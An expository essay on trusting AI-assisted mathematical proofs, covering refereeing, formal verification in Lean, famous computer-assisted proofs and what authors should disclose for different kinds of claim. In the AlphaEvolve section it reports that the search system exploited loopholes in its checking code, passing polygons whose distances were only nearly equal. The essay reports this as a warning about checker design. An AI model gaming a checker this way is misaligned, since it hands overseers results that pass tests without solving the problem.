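# Trust in AI-assisted mathematical proofs: what authors should disclose and what reviewers can check

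## How mathematicians come to trust a proof, and where AI enters

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement from assumptions that mathematicians already accept. For most of the subject's history, people wrote proofs and other people read them. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of both jobs, producing arguments for open problems and translating arguments into code that a computer can check. Some of the results are far too long for anyone to read. Fukui's *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) recounts how, in November 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as seventeen million lines of code. Mathematicians have argued since the 1970s about whether to believe a proof that nobody can read.

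### Proofs and referees

Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, quotes the number theorist Mel Nathanson for the textbook picture of a proof: "Each line in a proof is a simple consequence of the previous lines", or of theorems proved earlier. The chain starts from axioms, which are statements that mathematicians adopt without proof. Nearly everyone uses the same short list of axioms, a theory of sets called ZFC. A statement with a proof is called a theorem, and one that people believe but have not proved is called a conjecture.

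In *Formal Proof* (2008), Hales proves that 1 + 1 = 2 without skipping a step. He defines 1 as S(0), the number after 0, and 2 as S(1), the number after 1. He defines addition by two rules, a + 0 = a and a + S(b) = S(a + b). Then 1 + 1 = 1 + S(0) = S(1 + 0) = S(1) = 2. Journal proofs, by contrast, leave out routine steps, assume a great deal of background, and rely on pictures or intuition that a trained reader could turn into strict logic if pressed. Writing out every step would be impractical. Hales cites a calculation that the number 1 alone, written in the basic symbols of one well-known foundational system, would take over four trillion symbols. A published proof is therefore more like directions to an expert who could rebuild the full argument, and a step that the author thought too obvious to write down can contain an error. Euclid's first proposition has such a gap, because it assumes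 that two circles, each passing through the other's centre, must cross, which the axioms do not guarantee.

Before a journal publishes a proof, its editor asks one or more specialists, called referees, whether the paper is suitable for publication, including whether it is correct. Stoimenow (2012) notes in *Conduct and Correctness in Mathematical Publishing* that referees in mathematics often know who wrote the paper but remain anonymous to the author. Referees are volunteers, and they check less than outsiders often assume. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist writing as an outsider to mathematics, gathers reports from insiders and sociologists. Editors of leading journals told one interviewer that they first judge a paper's importance from quick opinions, and that correctness is checked later, slowly and without any guarantee. Nathanson thought that most papers in refereed journals are not really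 refereed. The American Mathematical Society's ethical guidelines place the main responsibility for correctness on the author. Fukui's essay is unrefereed and its summary is second-hand, but much of the evidence comes from referees and editors, who would have little reason to disparage their own work.

Refereeing can catch serious errors. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, Nick Katz's questions during the review exposed a gap that Wiles and Richard Taylor needed a year to repair. But few papers receive the scrutiny given to that proof, which was one of the most important results in decades and was read by the best available experts.

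Mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they have not checked. Hales gives the example of Frederick Almgren's "Big Paper", a 1,728-page work showing, roughly, that soap bubbles in higher dimensions are smooth. He reckoned that a reader would be lucky to work through it in a year, and asked whether the reputations of the author and editors were reason enough to cite it. In practice mathematicians often do rely on reputation, which can mislead them. Vladimir Voevodsky, one of the most admired mathematicians of his generation, found years after publication that a key lemma (an intermediate theorem) in one of his important papers was wrong, and that another of his well-known papers claimed something false. According to Fukui, the errors survived because nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail. Stoimenow points out that a flaw in one theorem puts everything built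 on it in doubt.

Use protects the mathematical literature from errors, to the extent that anything does. People apply a theorem, teach it, shorten its proof, or look for a second proof, and in doing so they come across weak points in the argument. The computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in 1979 that confidence in a theorem comes from this social process and not from formal derivation. The process is slow, needs readers, and works better for some errors than for others. Granville discusses flawed proofs that mathematicians could repair because the overall plan was robust, and also accepted "proofs" that turned out to be fundamentally wrong.

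### Language models

Most of the AI used in mathematical proofs is some kind of language model, a program that takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible next word or word-piece is. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine the probabilities. During training, an automatic procedure runs through an enormous body of text, and later through practice problems, gradually adjusting the weights to improve the output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, but the companies with the strongest models keep theirs private and sell access.

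Hyperparameters are settings that people choose for training or running a model. Training settings include the size of the network and how far each training step moves the weights. Settings for running a finished model include the random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of the model's random choices. The program makes these choices through random sampling, which means that it usually draws the next word at random, with more likely words coming up more often, instead of always taking the most likely one. A hyperparameter called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely words. Because of this randomness, the same model can give a correct proof the first time it is asked a question and a flawed one the second time.

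### Proof assistants

A proof assistant is software in which a mathematician, or a language model, writes a proof as code so that a computer can check every step. It brings back the completeness of the 1 + 1 = 2 example for theorems of realistic size. There are several, and the one mathematicians use most is Lean, which Leo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, introduces it with a theorem about as small as a theorem can be:

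```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  sorry
```

Here `two_eq_two` is a name. What stands between the colon and the `:=` is the formal statement, the theorem as written in Lean's language, in this case `2 = 2`. The proof goes after `by`. But `sorry` is no proof. It is a placeholder for one that the writer has yet to supply, and it will stand in for a proof of anything at all, `2 = 3` included. Lean lets the file through with a warning. To finish the job, the writer replaces the placeholder:

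```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  rfl
```

The command `rfl`, short for reflexivity, proves that a thing equals itself. Lean accepts it here and rejects it for `2 = 3`. Abramov then gets around this by declaring `2 = 3` as an axiom. Lean raises no error, and a proof that 2 + 2 = 6 follows in two lines.

In a proof assistant, a small core program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step. The kernel is deliberately small, so that an error anywhere else in the software cannot let a bad proof through. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports that the kernel of HOL Light, an older proof assistant, is just a few hundred lines long. An error in the kernel that lets it accept a proof of a false statement is called a soundness bug. One defence is an independent checker, a separately written program that rechecks a proof exported from the proof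 assistant.

Lean users build on Mathlib, a community-reviewed library, so they don't have to start each proof from the axioms. By October 2026, Mathlib held nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Someone who needs a standard inequality cites it from the library, much as an author cites a textbook.

### The four-colour theorem

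The debate over using computers in proofs began in 1976 with the four-colour theorem, long before Lean. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Francis Guthrie came across the problem in 1852 while colouring the counties of England. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Tait published another in 1880. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) records that both were wrong and that each stood for 11 years before anyone noticed.

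Mathematicians kept using Kempe's approach after his proof failed, and Wilson (2016) describes it in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*. Suppose some maps need five colours, and consider the smallest of them. A cluster of regions is called reducible if any four-colouring of the rest of the map can be extended to the cluster, perhaps after swapping some colours. The smallest five-colour map cannot contain a reducible cluster, because the rest of the map, being smaller, would have a four-colouring that could be extended to the cluster. It is therefore enough to find a list of reducible clusters such that every map must contain at least one of them. Kempe's list consisted of single regions with two, three, four or five sides. For the five-sided region he made two colour swaps at once, and P. J. Heawood pointed out in 1890 that the two swaps can interfere with each other.

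Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, made the approach work with a far longer list, which had 1,482 clusters in the published version (other accounts give 1,834). They worked through about 10,000 cases by hand to show that every map contains one of these clusters, and used some 1,200 hours of computer time to show that each cluster is reducible. They estimated that a person would have needed about five years of full-time work to check the computer's output for just one of the harder clusters.

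The refereeing was unusually good. The *Illinois Journal of Mathematics* gave the computer part to Frank Allaire, who had been close to a proof of his own, and the hand-worked part to Jean Mayer. Appel spent much of a sabbatical going through the details with Mayer step by step. Mathematicians still suggested, and some perhaps hoped, that the printouts contained an error. Others objected that the proof gave no reason why the theorem should be true. Independent checking was slow. A contributor to *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994) reports that by 1981 Ulrich Schmidt had covered about 40 percent of 400 key pages and corrected 15 errors. None of the errors that people found was fatal.

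In the 1990s Robertson, Sanders and colleagues still described the proof as one that had "not been fully accepted". They tried to read it, gave up after a week, and spent a year constructing their own version, with 633 clusters. According to Wilson, they worried less about the computer than about the part done by hand, which nobody had independently checked in full. In their own proof, they used a computer for that part too.

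Even then a reader had to trust the code. Gonthier explains in *Formal Proof* (2008) that running a program again is weak evidence, because a programmer's mistake produces the same wrong answer every time. He set out to prove in Coq, a proof assistant, that part of the newer code was correct. He succeeded, but then worried about whether he had proved the right statement about the code. He concluded that the only way to settle this was to formalize the whole theorem, which he finished doing in 2005. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) observes that there was still no proof of the theorem that a person could check without a computer.

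### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs, which fills π/√18, or about 74 percent, of the space. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. It reduces the problem from infinitely many balls to one ball and its near neighbours, and uses a graph, a diagram of points and connecting lines, to represent each arrangement that might be denser than the pyramid. A computer then lists all the possible graphs and rules them out one at a time. The submission was about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer files.

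The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, where one to three is normal. They could not go through all the code, so they tested it for consistency and reconstructed the reasoning behind it. After several years they reported that they were 99 percent certain the proof was correct, but could not check all the computations. That would be a very good review for most scientific papers, but most mathematicians already believed the conjecture, and the proof was meant to remove the remaining doubt. A claimed proof from around 1990 had also given recent reason for caution, since Hales himself had published counterexamples to it. According to Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, the referees became exhausted and quit, and full publication came nearly eight years after submission. The *Annals* issued a policy with the published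 proof, conceding that its reviewers might not check the computer part of such a proof line by line and would look instead at how the authors had guarded against error.

Hales meanwhile decided to "bypass the referees". In 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to write out the entire proof in a form that a proof assistant could check. An international team finished it in 2014. It took an estimated 20 work-years and about 500,000 lines of code. At least three groups ran all the parts of the check, the longest of which takes about 5,000 hours of processor time. Mark Adams also exported the main part to a second system, which confirmed it.

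Two details of the project matter for everything that AI has since produced. One is the formal statement. It does not mention density at all. It states that for every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the number N of ball centres inside a sphere of radius r satisfies

N ≤ πr³/√18 + cr².

A reader has to do a little work to recognize Kepler's conjecture in this inequality. Each ball has volume 4π/3 and the sphere has volume 4πr³/3, so the balls fill roughly N/r³ of the sphere. Dividing the inequality by r³ bounds that fraction by π/√18 + c/r, and c/r goes to zero as r grows. The formal statement therefore captures the conjecture, but a person established that by reading it, not a computer. A formal statement has statement fidelity when it means the same thing as the theorem in the paper.

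Flyspeck checked a different proof from the one the referees had struggled with. Hales rewrote the argument during the project, using a different way of dividing space. The team corrected hundreds of small errors and found a more serious one in the original text. Hales and colleagues therefore decline to say that anyone has formally verified the original proof, or that its code is free of bugs. A formal proof has argument fidelity when it follows the argument written in the paper. Flyspeck shows that the conjecture is true, but it does not have argument fidelity to the 1998 papers.

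### Where AI enters

Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, observes that in both of these cases people devised the strategy and could explain it to one another, while the computer did the work that was too tedious for them. His essay is a polemic, but this description is fair. AI changes this division of work at three points in making a proof.

An AI system can suggest a conjecture, a construction or a counterexample. *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer* (2024), a survey for mathematicians, devotes a section to neural networks used as search tools. A counterexample found by such a search is easy to trust, because a single number can refute a claim about all whole numbers and anyone can test it. That number is a certificate, an object that lets others check a result without knowing how it was found. A list of coefficients or a formal proof can also serve as a certificate,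 but a promising idea for a proof certifies nothing until someone carries it out.

A language model can also write the argument in ordinary mathematical prose. This use of AI puts the most strain on the old system of relying on human readers. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, reports that websites collecting open problems already hold dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but no expert has volunteered to check a substantial number of them, and in several cases the people who submitted them say they are unqualified to do so. Tao expects such proofs to accumulate faster than anyone can verify them, and then to overwhelm the volunteers who referee for journals.

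Finally, AI can translate ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language, which is called autoformalization. Hales dates its arrival as a practical tool to 2026. In September of that year, Anthropic announced that its AI had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean. Flyspeck had taken 20 work-years to produce one twenty-sixth as many lines. Line counts are a crude measure, however, because AI-written code is often bloated. One team later cut such a project from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes a middle way in which a mathematician guides the definitions and statements while the model writes the rest. He found that about ten hours of classes were enough preparation to check that his own papers had been formalized correctly.

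A single project can involve all of this. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. According to Gamburd, about ten thousand software agents produced it in 88 hours, as a 166-page text with 616,000 lines of Lean. When he wrote his account, soon after the release, nobody had publicly claimed to have read the whole text.

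Asking whether one should trust a proof like that runs together three questions that need different evidence:

1. Is the theorem true?
2. Is the written argument right?
3. Is the account of how it was found accurate?

The older cases already show that the first two questions, whether a theorem is true and whether the paper's argument for it is correct, are separate. Kempe's theorem was true, but his argument was wrong. Flyspeck settled the truth of the Kepler conjecture but did not certify the original papers. A formal proof with statement fidelity shows that the theorem is true, but it bears on the paper's argument only if it also has argument fidelity.

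The third question hardly came up for Appel and Haken, whose methods were no secret, but it comes up constantly now. Tao complains that announcements of AI results often leave out how many attempts the system made, how much human help and computing it had, and how much of the answer was already in the literature. Checking the proof does not reveal any of this. Lean accepts the same file whether a model wrote it on the first try or on the ten-thousandth with a specialist's guidance. The difference matters to anyone deciding who deserves the credit or what the model could do with the next problem.

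## Which code, data, weights and settings a reader needs

A reader needs much less information to check a proof than to find one. Splitting a large number into prime factors can take a computer years, but multiplying the factors to check the result takes an instant. The check is the same whether the factors came from an algorithm, a neural network or a lucky guess. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) uses this difference to test AI systems with problems that require a mathematical discovery but whose answers a fixed program can check.

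What authors should release therefore depends on what they claim. Prompts and training logs mostly help a reader judge the account of how a result was found, and seldom help in deciding whether the theorem is true. The table lists what a reader needs for five kinds of claim. "No" means that a reader can do without the item, not that authors should withhold it. "Compute" means a record of the computing power used to find the result.

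| Claim | Code | Data | Weights | Hyperparameters | Prompts | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem, with a written proof | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| An object has a stated property | Checking program | The object itself | No | No | No | No |
| A theorem whose proof contains a network's output | Error-bounding program | Exact coefficients | Only if the proof is about the network itself | The network's layout, in that case | No | No |
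| A pattern in mathematical data | Programs that made the data and trained the network | Yes | Useful | Yes, with failed runs | Seldom any | Useful |
| An AI system can do a certain task | Scoring program and any tools around the model | The problems and all the answers | Exact model version | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the number of attempts |

### A written proof

When a mathematician publishes a proof that a language model wrote in ordinary prose, the text contains everything the theorem rests on: the definitions, the steps, and the earlier theorems it cites. A reader who can follow the steps doesn't need the prompts, weights or random seed to check the proof. A transcript of the conversation with the model wouldn't fix a wrong step or add anything to a correct proof.

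*From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) surveys recent AI-assisted results in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. One is a proof by Y. Wu about the entropy, or uncertainty, of certain random bits. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found the argument under Wu's guidance. Wu then simplified it, wrote a self-contained version and took responsibility for it. A reader can check that version without using the model.

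The survey also contains a case where the amount of AI used in a paper is a poor guide to what a reader needs. In September 2026 several groups released proofs of the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, which concerns a string of random bits and a noisy copy of it. The conjecture states that no yes-or-no question about one string reveals more about the other than asking for a single bit. Mahdavifar and Beirami directed AI systems that produced their proof and its detailed derivations. They ran numerical calculations only as a sanity check, and the proof doesn't depend on them. Ky and Tran devised their own approach and used ChatGPT to develop the proofs. Their argument depends on computer calculations that cover whole ranges of parameter values, so a reader needs the code. Ky and Tran therefore have more to release, even though AI did less of their work by the two teams' own accounts.

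A proof may be published without any competent person having read it. Tian and Narayanan want authors to state who checked the reasoning, and they do not count a review by another AI model as independent expert verification. Readers can then see how much checking remains, though the statement cannot replace that checking.

### A construction or counterexample

Many open problems ask for an object, such as a dense packing, a graph with many edges and no triangles, or a number that refutes a conjecture. The object is then its own certificate, so a reader needs the complete object in exact form and a way to test it.

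AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for mathematical objects. A language model rewrites computer programs, an evaluator runs each program and scores the result, and the better programs go back to the model. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems.

One of the problems concerns Kakeya sets. Take a prime p and do arithmetic with the numbers 0 to p − 1, going back to 0 after p − 1. This gives p³ points (x, y, z). A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the problem is to make it as small as possible. For primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set with three parts. Let S be the set of squares, including 0, and let g = (p − 1)/4. The parts are:

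- the points (x, (q₁ + q₂)/2 − x² − g, (q₁ − q₂)/2), for every x and every q₁ and q₂ in S;
- the points (0, y, z) for which y + z² is in S;
- the points (0, y, 0), for every y.

School algebra is enough to confirm that this is a Kakeya set. A line in the direction (1, b, c) consists of the points (x, y₀ + bx, z₀ + cx), where x runs through all p values. It lies in the first part of the set if these two expressions are squares for every x:

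x² + (b + c)x + (y₀ + z₀ + g)

x² + (b − c)x + (y₀ − z₀ + g)

Completing the square lets us choose y₀ and z₀ so that the expressions equal (x + (b + c)/2)² and (x + (b − c)/2)². The other two parts of the set provide the lines along which x is 0.

The size of the set takes longer to work out. Georgiev and colleagues give it as p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8, slightly better than the best earlier result. For p = 5, the formula gives 53 points out of 125, and listing the points gives the same number. Counting can confirm the formula only for the primes someone has tried, so the team needed a proof that it holds for infinitely many primes. Deep Think, another Google system, wrote one, and a third system, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with computed sizes, so the team checked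 the argument by hand. A reader who wants to trust the four-dimensional result for all such primes has to check a written proof, even though an AI system found the construction by search.

The checking program needs as much scrutiny as the object. In the blog post *math discovery at scale*, Tao says AlphaEvolve was good at exploiting loopholes in the team's checking code. One problem asked for a polygon in which each corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The first checker accepted distances that were only nearly equal, so it let through polygons that did not solve the problem. Georgiev and colleagues mention a related trap, in which the program tests a condition only at sample points although it must hold everywhere. A function can be positive at a thousand sample points and negative between two of them. Readers therefore need the checking code, and ideally the object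 in a form that lets them write their own checker.

Google DeepMind's *Mathematical Problem Repository for AlphaEvolve* (2025) has a page for each of the 67 problems. Many, but not all, also have a notebook with the prompt, the checking code, the starting program and the final evolved program. The repository does not include the code to run AlphaEvolve, but nobody needs that code to check a construction. Its owners expect to keep changing the repository, so a paper that relies on it should say which version it used. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, does this by citing commit 8f44745 of 11 July 2026, a saved snapshot with its own identifier. The American Mathematical Society's *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2017) also raise concerns about the long-term stability of repositories.

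Readers can check a mathematical object without knowing how it was found. GPT-5.5 Pro found a counterexample to the Gaussian completely monotone conjecture, a roughly ten-year-old claim about how entropy changes as random noise is added. Gu and Sellke published the counterexample, an explicit probability distribution, and analysed it with conventional mathematics and rigorous computation. Tian and Narayanan could not tell from the paper whether the model had produced it after one prompt or a long exchange. That information matters to anyone studying the model, but readers don't need it to check the counterexample.

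A certificate may prove a different claim from the theorem. Tian and Narayanan discuss a result by Papailiopoulos on the binary deletion channel, which drops bits from a message at random without marking the gaps. Its capacity is the highest rate at which reliable communication is possible. Papailiopoulos, working with teams of AI agents, announced bounds that fix the capacity to within a hundredth of a bit, and released data and code for rigorous checks of the computations. But a further argument has to connect the computations to the capacity, and Papailiopoulos reported not fully understanding the proof. Tian and Narayanan therefore treat the result as provisional. Rerunning the released code would not change that, because the doubt is about the connecting argument.

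### A network's output inside the proof

Some proofs use an approximate solution of an equation, which a neural network can supply. The author then shows that an exact solution must lie close to it.

Suppose a model proposes 1.414 as a root of x² − 2. It is not quite a root, since 1.414² = 1.999396. Define

T(x) = x − 0.3536(x² − 2).

If T leaves a number unchanged, then x² − 2 must be zero there, so the number is an exact root. The task is to show that T leaves some number near 1.414 unchanged, and that takes two calculations:

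1. T moves 1.414 to about 1.414214, a shift of about 0.00021.
2. The slope of T is 1 − 0.7072x. Between 1.413 and 1.415 it falls from about 0.0007 to −0.0007, so it stays below 0.001 in size.

Because the slope is so small, T brings any two points in this interval at least a thousand times closer together. Mathematicians call such a map a contraction. Every point in the interval is within 0.001 of 1.414, so T sends it to within 0.000001 of T(1.414), and hence to within 0.00022 of 1.414, which is still inside the interval. Applying T repeatedly therefore shrinks the whole interval towards a single number, which T leaves unchanged. That number is a true root, and it lies within 0.001 of 1.414.

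The argument does not depend on where 1.414 came from, or 0.3536, which is roughly 1/(2 × 1.414). A bad choice in place of 0.3536 would have made the slope too large, and the test would have failed. The test would also have failed on this scale if the model had output 1.5 instead of 1.414, because T moves 1.5 by about 0.088.

A computer rounds its results, so a rigorous computation has to keep track of the rounding. Interval arithmetic does this by replacing each number with a range that certainly contains it, such as 0.333 to 0.334 for one third, and rounding outwards at every step. *The Evolution of Computer-Assisted Proof In Analysis* (2026) credits Oscar Lanford with the proof that became the model for later ones. In 1982 Lanford used interval arithmetic and a contraction to prove that a certain function from chaos theory exists.

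The same test works when the unknown is a whole function instead of a number. *Computer-assisted proofs of periodic solutions of state-dependent delay equations beyond perturbative regimes* (2026) applies it to equations in which the present rate of change depends on the past, and how far back depends on the solution itself. No neural network was involved. The test requires

Y + Z₁r + ½Z₂r² ≤ r.

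Here Y bounds how far the map moves the approximate solution, Z₁ bounds the slope there, Z₂ bounds how quickly the slope can change, and r is the distance within which the true solution must lie. In one of the theorems Y is 8.54 × 10⁻¹⁰, Z₁ is 0.569, Z₂ is 3.36 × 10⁵ and r is 2 × 10⁻⁹. The left side comes to about 1.993 × 10⁻⁹, which is just below r. A second condition, that Z₁ + Z₂r is below 1, holds easily. Because the first margin is so small, the exact coefficients of the approximate solution matter, and coefficients rounded to six decimal places could not support a claim this sharp.

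*Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (Wang, Bennani and colleagues, 2025) used physics-informed neural networks, which learn from an equation instead of from examples, to look for approximate solutions with unstable singularities. A singularity is a point where a solution of the equations for a fluid develops an infinite gradient in finite time, and an unstable one disappears if the starting conditions are even slightly off. Training reduces the residual, which is what remains after substituting a candidate into the equation. For example, substituting x = 1.414 into x² − 2 = 0 leaves a residual of −0.000604. Most of the paper's candidates had residuals between about 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁷, and two solutions of a simplified one-dimensional model reached about 10⁻¹³. A follow-up, *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025), extended this precision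 to more unstable cases.

These were numerical discoveries, not yet theorems. The team measured each residual on a dense grid of points, which leaves the gaps between them unchecked. It described a rigorous proof for the one-dimensional model as a manuscript in preparation. The September 2025 version of the paper explains the networks' design and names the open-source library used for training. It leaves the exact residual formulas and the grids to a supplement promised for a later version, and does not link to the trained networks. A reader could try the method with this information, but would have to recreate the candidates before turning them into theorems.

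If the candidate solution is available, someone else can do the rigorous proof. Wang and colleagues recall that an earlier team used a neural network to find the profile of a possible singularity in a fluid with a boundary, and that Chen and Hou, working separately, proved that such a singularity occurs. *On the non-uniqueness of solutions of the axi-symmetric swirl-free Navier-Stokes equations, II* (2026) mentions both neural networks and classical numerical methods as sources of candidates for this type of proof. The steps after finding a candidate are the same for both methods.

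Shavit, Wang and Buckmaster (2026) made the fullest release so far, with *Rigorously Certified Neural-Network Computation of Nonlinear Water Waves at Near-Machine Precision*. They trained a network to find the shapes of steep water waves under gravity and surface tension. They then replaced one of its outputs with an explicit sum of cosines of degree 150, refined the coefficients with a standard numerical method, and fixed each stored coefficient as an exact fraction. The later steps do not use the weights or training history. On a sample of points, the largest residual was about 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁴. An interval computation with two million grid points, and explicit bounds for the gaps between them, then proved that the residual nowhere exceeds 1.78 × 10⁻¹³. This bound is about nine times larger because it allows for the worst case at every step. The whole computation took an estimated 2 hours and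 50 minutes. The repository contains the coefficients, the interval code, the run logs, checksums, a Lean development and the exact software versions.

Shavit and colleagues say explicitly that they have not proved that an exact wave exists. In terms of the example with 1.414, they have shown that the residual is tiny but have not yet bounded the slope. A small residual alone does not prove that a solution exists. For example, x² + 0.0001 is only 0.0001 at x = 0, but no real number makes it zero.

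A language model helped substantially with both the interval code and the Lean code, and the authors go a little too far in claiming that the result does not depend on the model's reliability. They argue that interval arithmetic and Lean's kernel do the checking, which is right for the deductions in Lean. But Lean takes two numerical bounds from the interval program as assumptions and does not recompute them, so a mistake in that program would carry over into the final theorem. The authors themselves consider the program too long and delicate for ordinary peer review to audit line by line. The best safeguard would be for someone else to write a second interval program and run it on the same coefficients, which anyone can do because the coefficients are public.

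Some candidates have not yet been rigorously verified. *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³* (2026) presents one for the open question of whether an ideal fluid without boundaries can develop a singularity. A neural network found the profile, and the authors converted it into piecewise polynomials, which are easier to bound rigorously. A companion paper, *Stability Framework for the Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³* (2026), reduces one remaining part of the proof, the stability of the profile, to a finite list of numerical conditions. No one has verified these conditions yet, so the profile is still only evidence that a singularity can develop.

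In the water-wave and Euler papers, a simpler formula replaces the network before the rigorous work begins. But when the network itself is the approximate solution, a reader does need the exact weights and the layout of the layers. *Trustworthy AI in numerics* (2025) develops algorithms that compute rigorous error bounds for such a trained network. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (2026) describes an earlier method that needs the weights to bound what the network can output. The paper's own method bounds the error in one particular output and needs only that output, so authors can use it while keeping their weights private.

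### A pattern that suggested a conjecture

Neural networks helped mathematicians find conjectures before language models could write research-level proofs. The best-known example comes from knot theory. A knot is a closed loop in space, and mathematicians tell knots apart with invariants, quantities that stay the same when the loop bends or stretches. Some invariants are geometric and others are algebraic. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) suspected an undiscovered link between the two kinds. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, they trained a network to predict the signature, an algebraic invariant, from a list of geometric ones. On knots it had not seen before, the network was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

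The team then measured which inputs affected the predictions most, retraining the network ten times with different seeds and different splits of the data to make sure that the ranking was stable. Three inputs stood out. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope, and found that a straight-line formula based on the slope alone was also right 78 percent of the time. This led to a conjecture. Write σ for the signature and vol for the hyperbolic volume, which measures the size of the space around the knot. The conjecture was that constants c₁ and c₂ exist such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

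|2σ − slope| < c₁ vol + c₂.

Several large datasets supported it, but it was false. The team's data included about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and about a million random knots with 80 crossings. To look for exceptions, the team also built nearly 36,000 knots from braids of a special form, and these included counterexamples. The team then proved a corrected inequality,

|2σ − slope| ≤ c vol / inj³,

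where inj is another geometric invariant, the injectivity radius.

Davies and colleagues acknowledge that the 78 percent accuracy and the pattern held only for the knots they sampled. A reader judging such a pattern therefore needs to know how the authors chose their data and what they left out. Here the software failed to compute the injectivity radius for 2.8 to 7.8 percent of knots, depending on the dataset. If these failures were concentrated among unusual knots, the data would be sparsest where a counterexample was most likely.

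Training settings and failed runs matter for a similar reason. Someone who tests a hundred unrelated pairs of invariants at the usual 5 percent significance level should expect about five to look related by chance. Davies and colleagues state that they chose reasonable settings for the knot network in advance and did not need to tune them. That makes a chance result less likely, and the gap between 25 and 78 percent is far too large for tuning to explain. If the pattern were weaker, a reader would need the full list of what they had tried. A failed run is only weak evidence against a pattern, because the relationship may be too complicated for that network to learn.

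A reader can check the theorem without the code, datasets or networks, because its proof is an ordinary mathematical argument in a separate paper. The team also released notebooks that regenerate the results, which help a reader check the account of the discovery.

In the same paper, a second project used a network to study a 40-year-old problem about symmetric groups, the groups of all ways to reorder a list. This led to a formula that held in about three million cases covering the smaller groups and in more than 130,000 sampled from larger ones. After what had happened with the knots, the paper was right to present the general formula as a conjecture.

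### A claim about what the AI can do

A company may announce a proof to show how capable its model is. Suppose the model has a 2 percent chance of solving a problem on each try. If it makes 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. If the company publishes only the successful try, readers get a valid proof but cannot tell that the model fails on nearly every try. They also need the number of attempts, the failed attempts, and how the correct proof was picked out.

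Readers also need to know what help people gave the system. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the person using it was an expert on the problem. In one experiment, they used it to search for small Nikodym sets in a plane of q² points. The best known construction leaves out about q^(3/2) points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found only sets that left out roughly q log q points, which is far fewer when q is large. The team then added to the prompt that q^(3/2) was possible, without saying how, and AlphaEvolve eventually reached that figure. A reader who saw only the final construction could not know that the prompt had included the target.

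A reader doesn't need the training data to check a construction, but does need it to judge how much of the construction to count as a discovery. AlphaEvolve produced a valid Kakeya set in four dimensions that turned out to be almost the same as one in an earlier paper. Georgiev and colleagues note that they had not explicitly given AlphaEvolve that paper. But the language model inside AlphaEvolve might have been trained on it, and an outsider cannot rule that out without a record of the training data.

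Their paper, unusually, covers all the problems they tried, including those where AlphaEvolve did worse than the existing literature. It also gives some idea of cost. On one fairly simple problem, a cheap language model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but could still beat the best published bound for a few dollars. On the harder Nikodym problem, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions. The notebook for an earlier report, *Results of AlphaEvolve*, contains only the cases where the system beat the state of the art, along with code to check them. A reader needs nothing more to verify those results, but cannot use the notebook to estimate a success rate.

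A test planned in advance gives better evidence than a collection of announcements. Tao describes one called First Proof, in which mathematicians contribute research problems that they have solved but never posted online. For the second batch, the organizers gave ten problems to four AI systems under controlled conditions, and experts refereed the answers. Seven problems received at least one answer that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revision, at a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Because the organizers fixed the list of problems beforehand, the result includes the three failures. Seven is the combined score of four systems, so a single system may have solved fewer.

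### Running the model again

Rerunning a closed language model rarely produces the same output, so it is harder to check a result by repeating the work, as experimental scientists do. The model samples words at random, and one different word early on can change the rest of an argument. Fixing the random seed, where the company allows it, does not always help, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which of two nearly equally likely words the model picks. The company may also change the model or its hidden instructions without changing the name, and it eventually retires the model.

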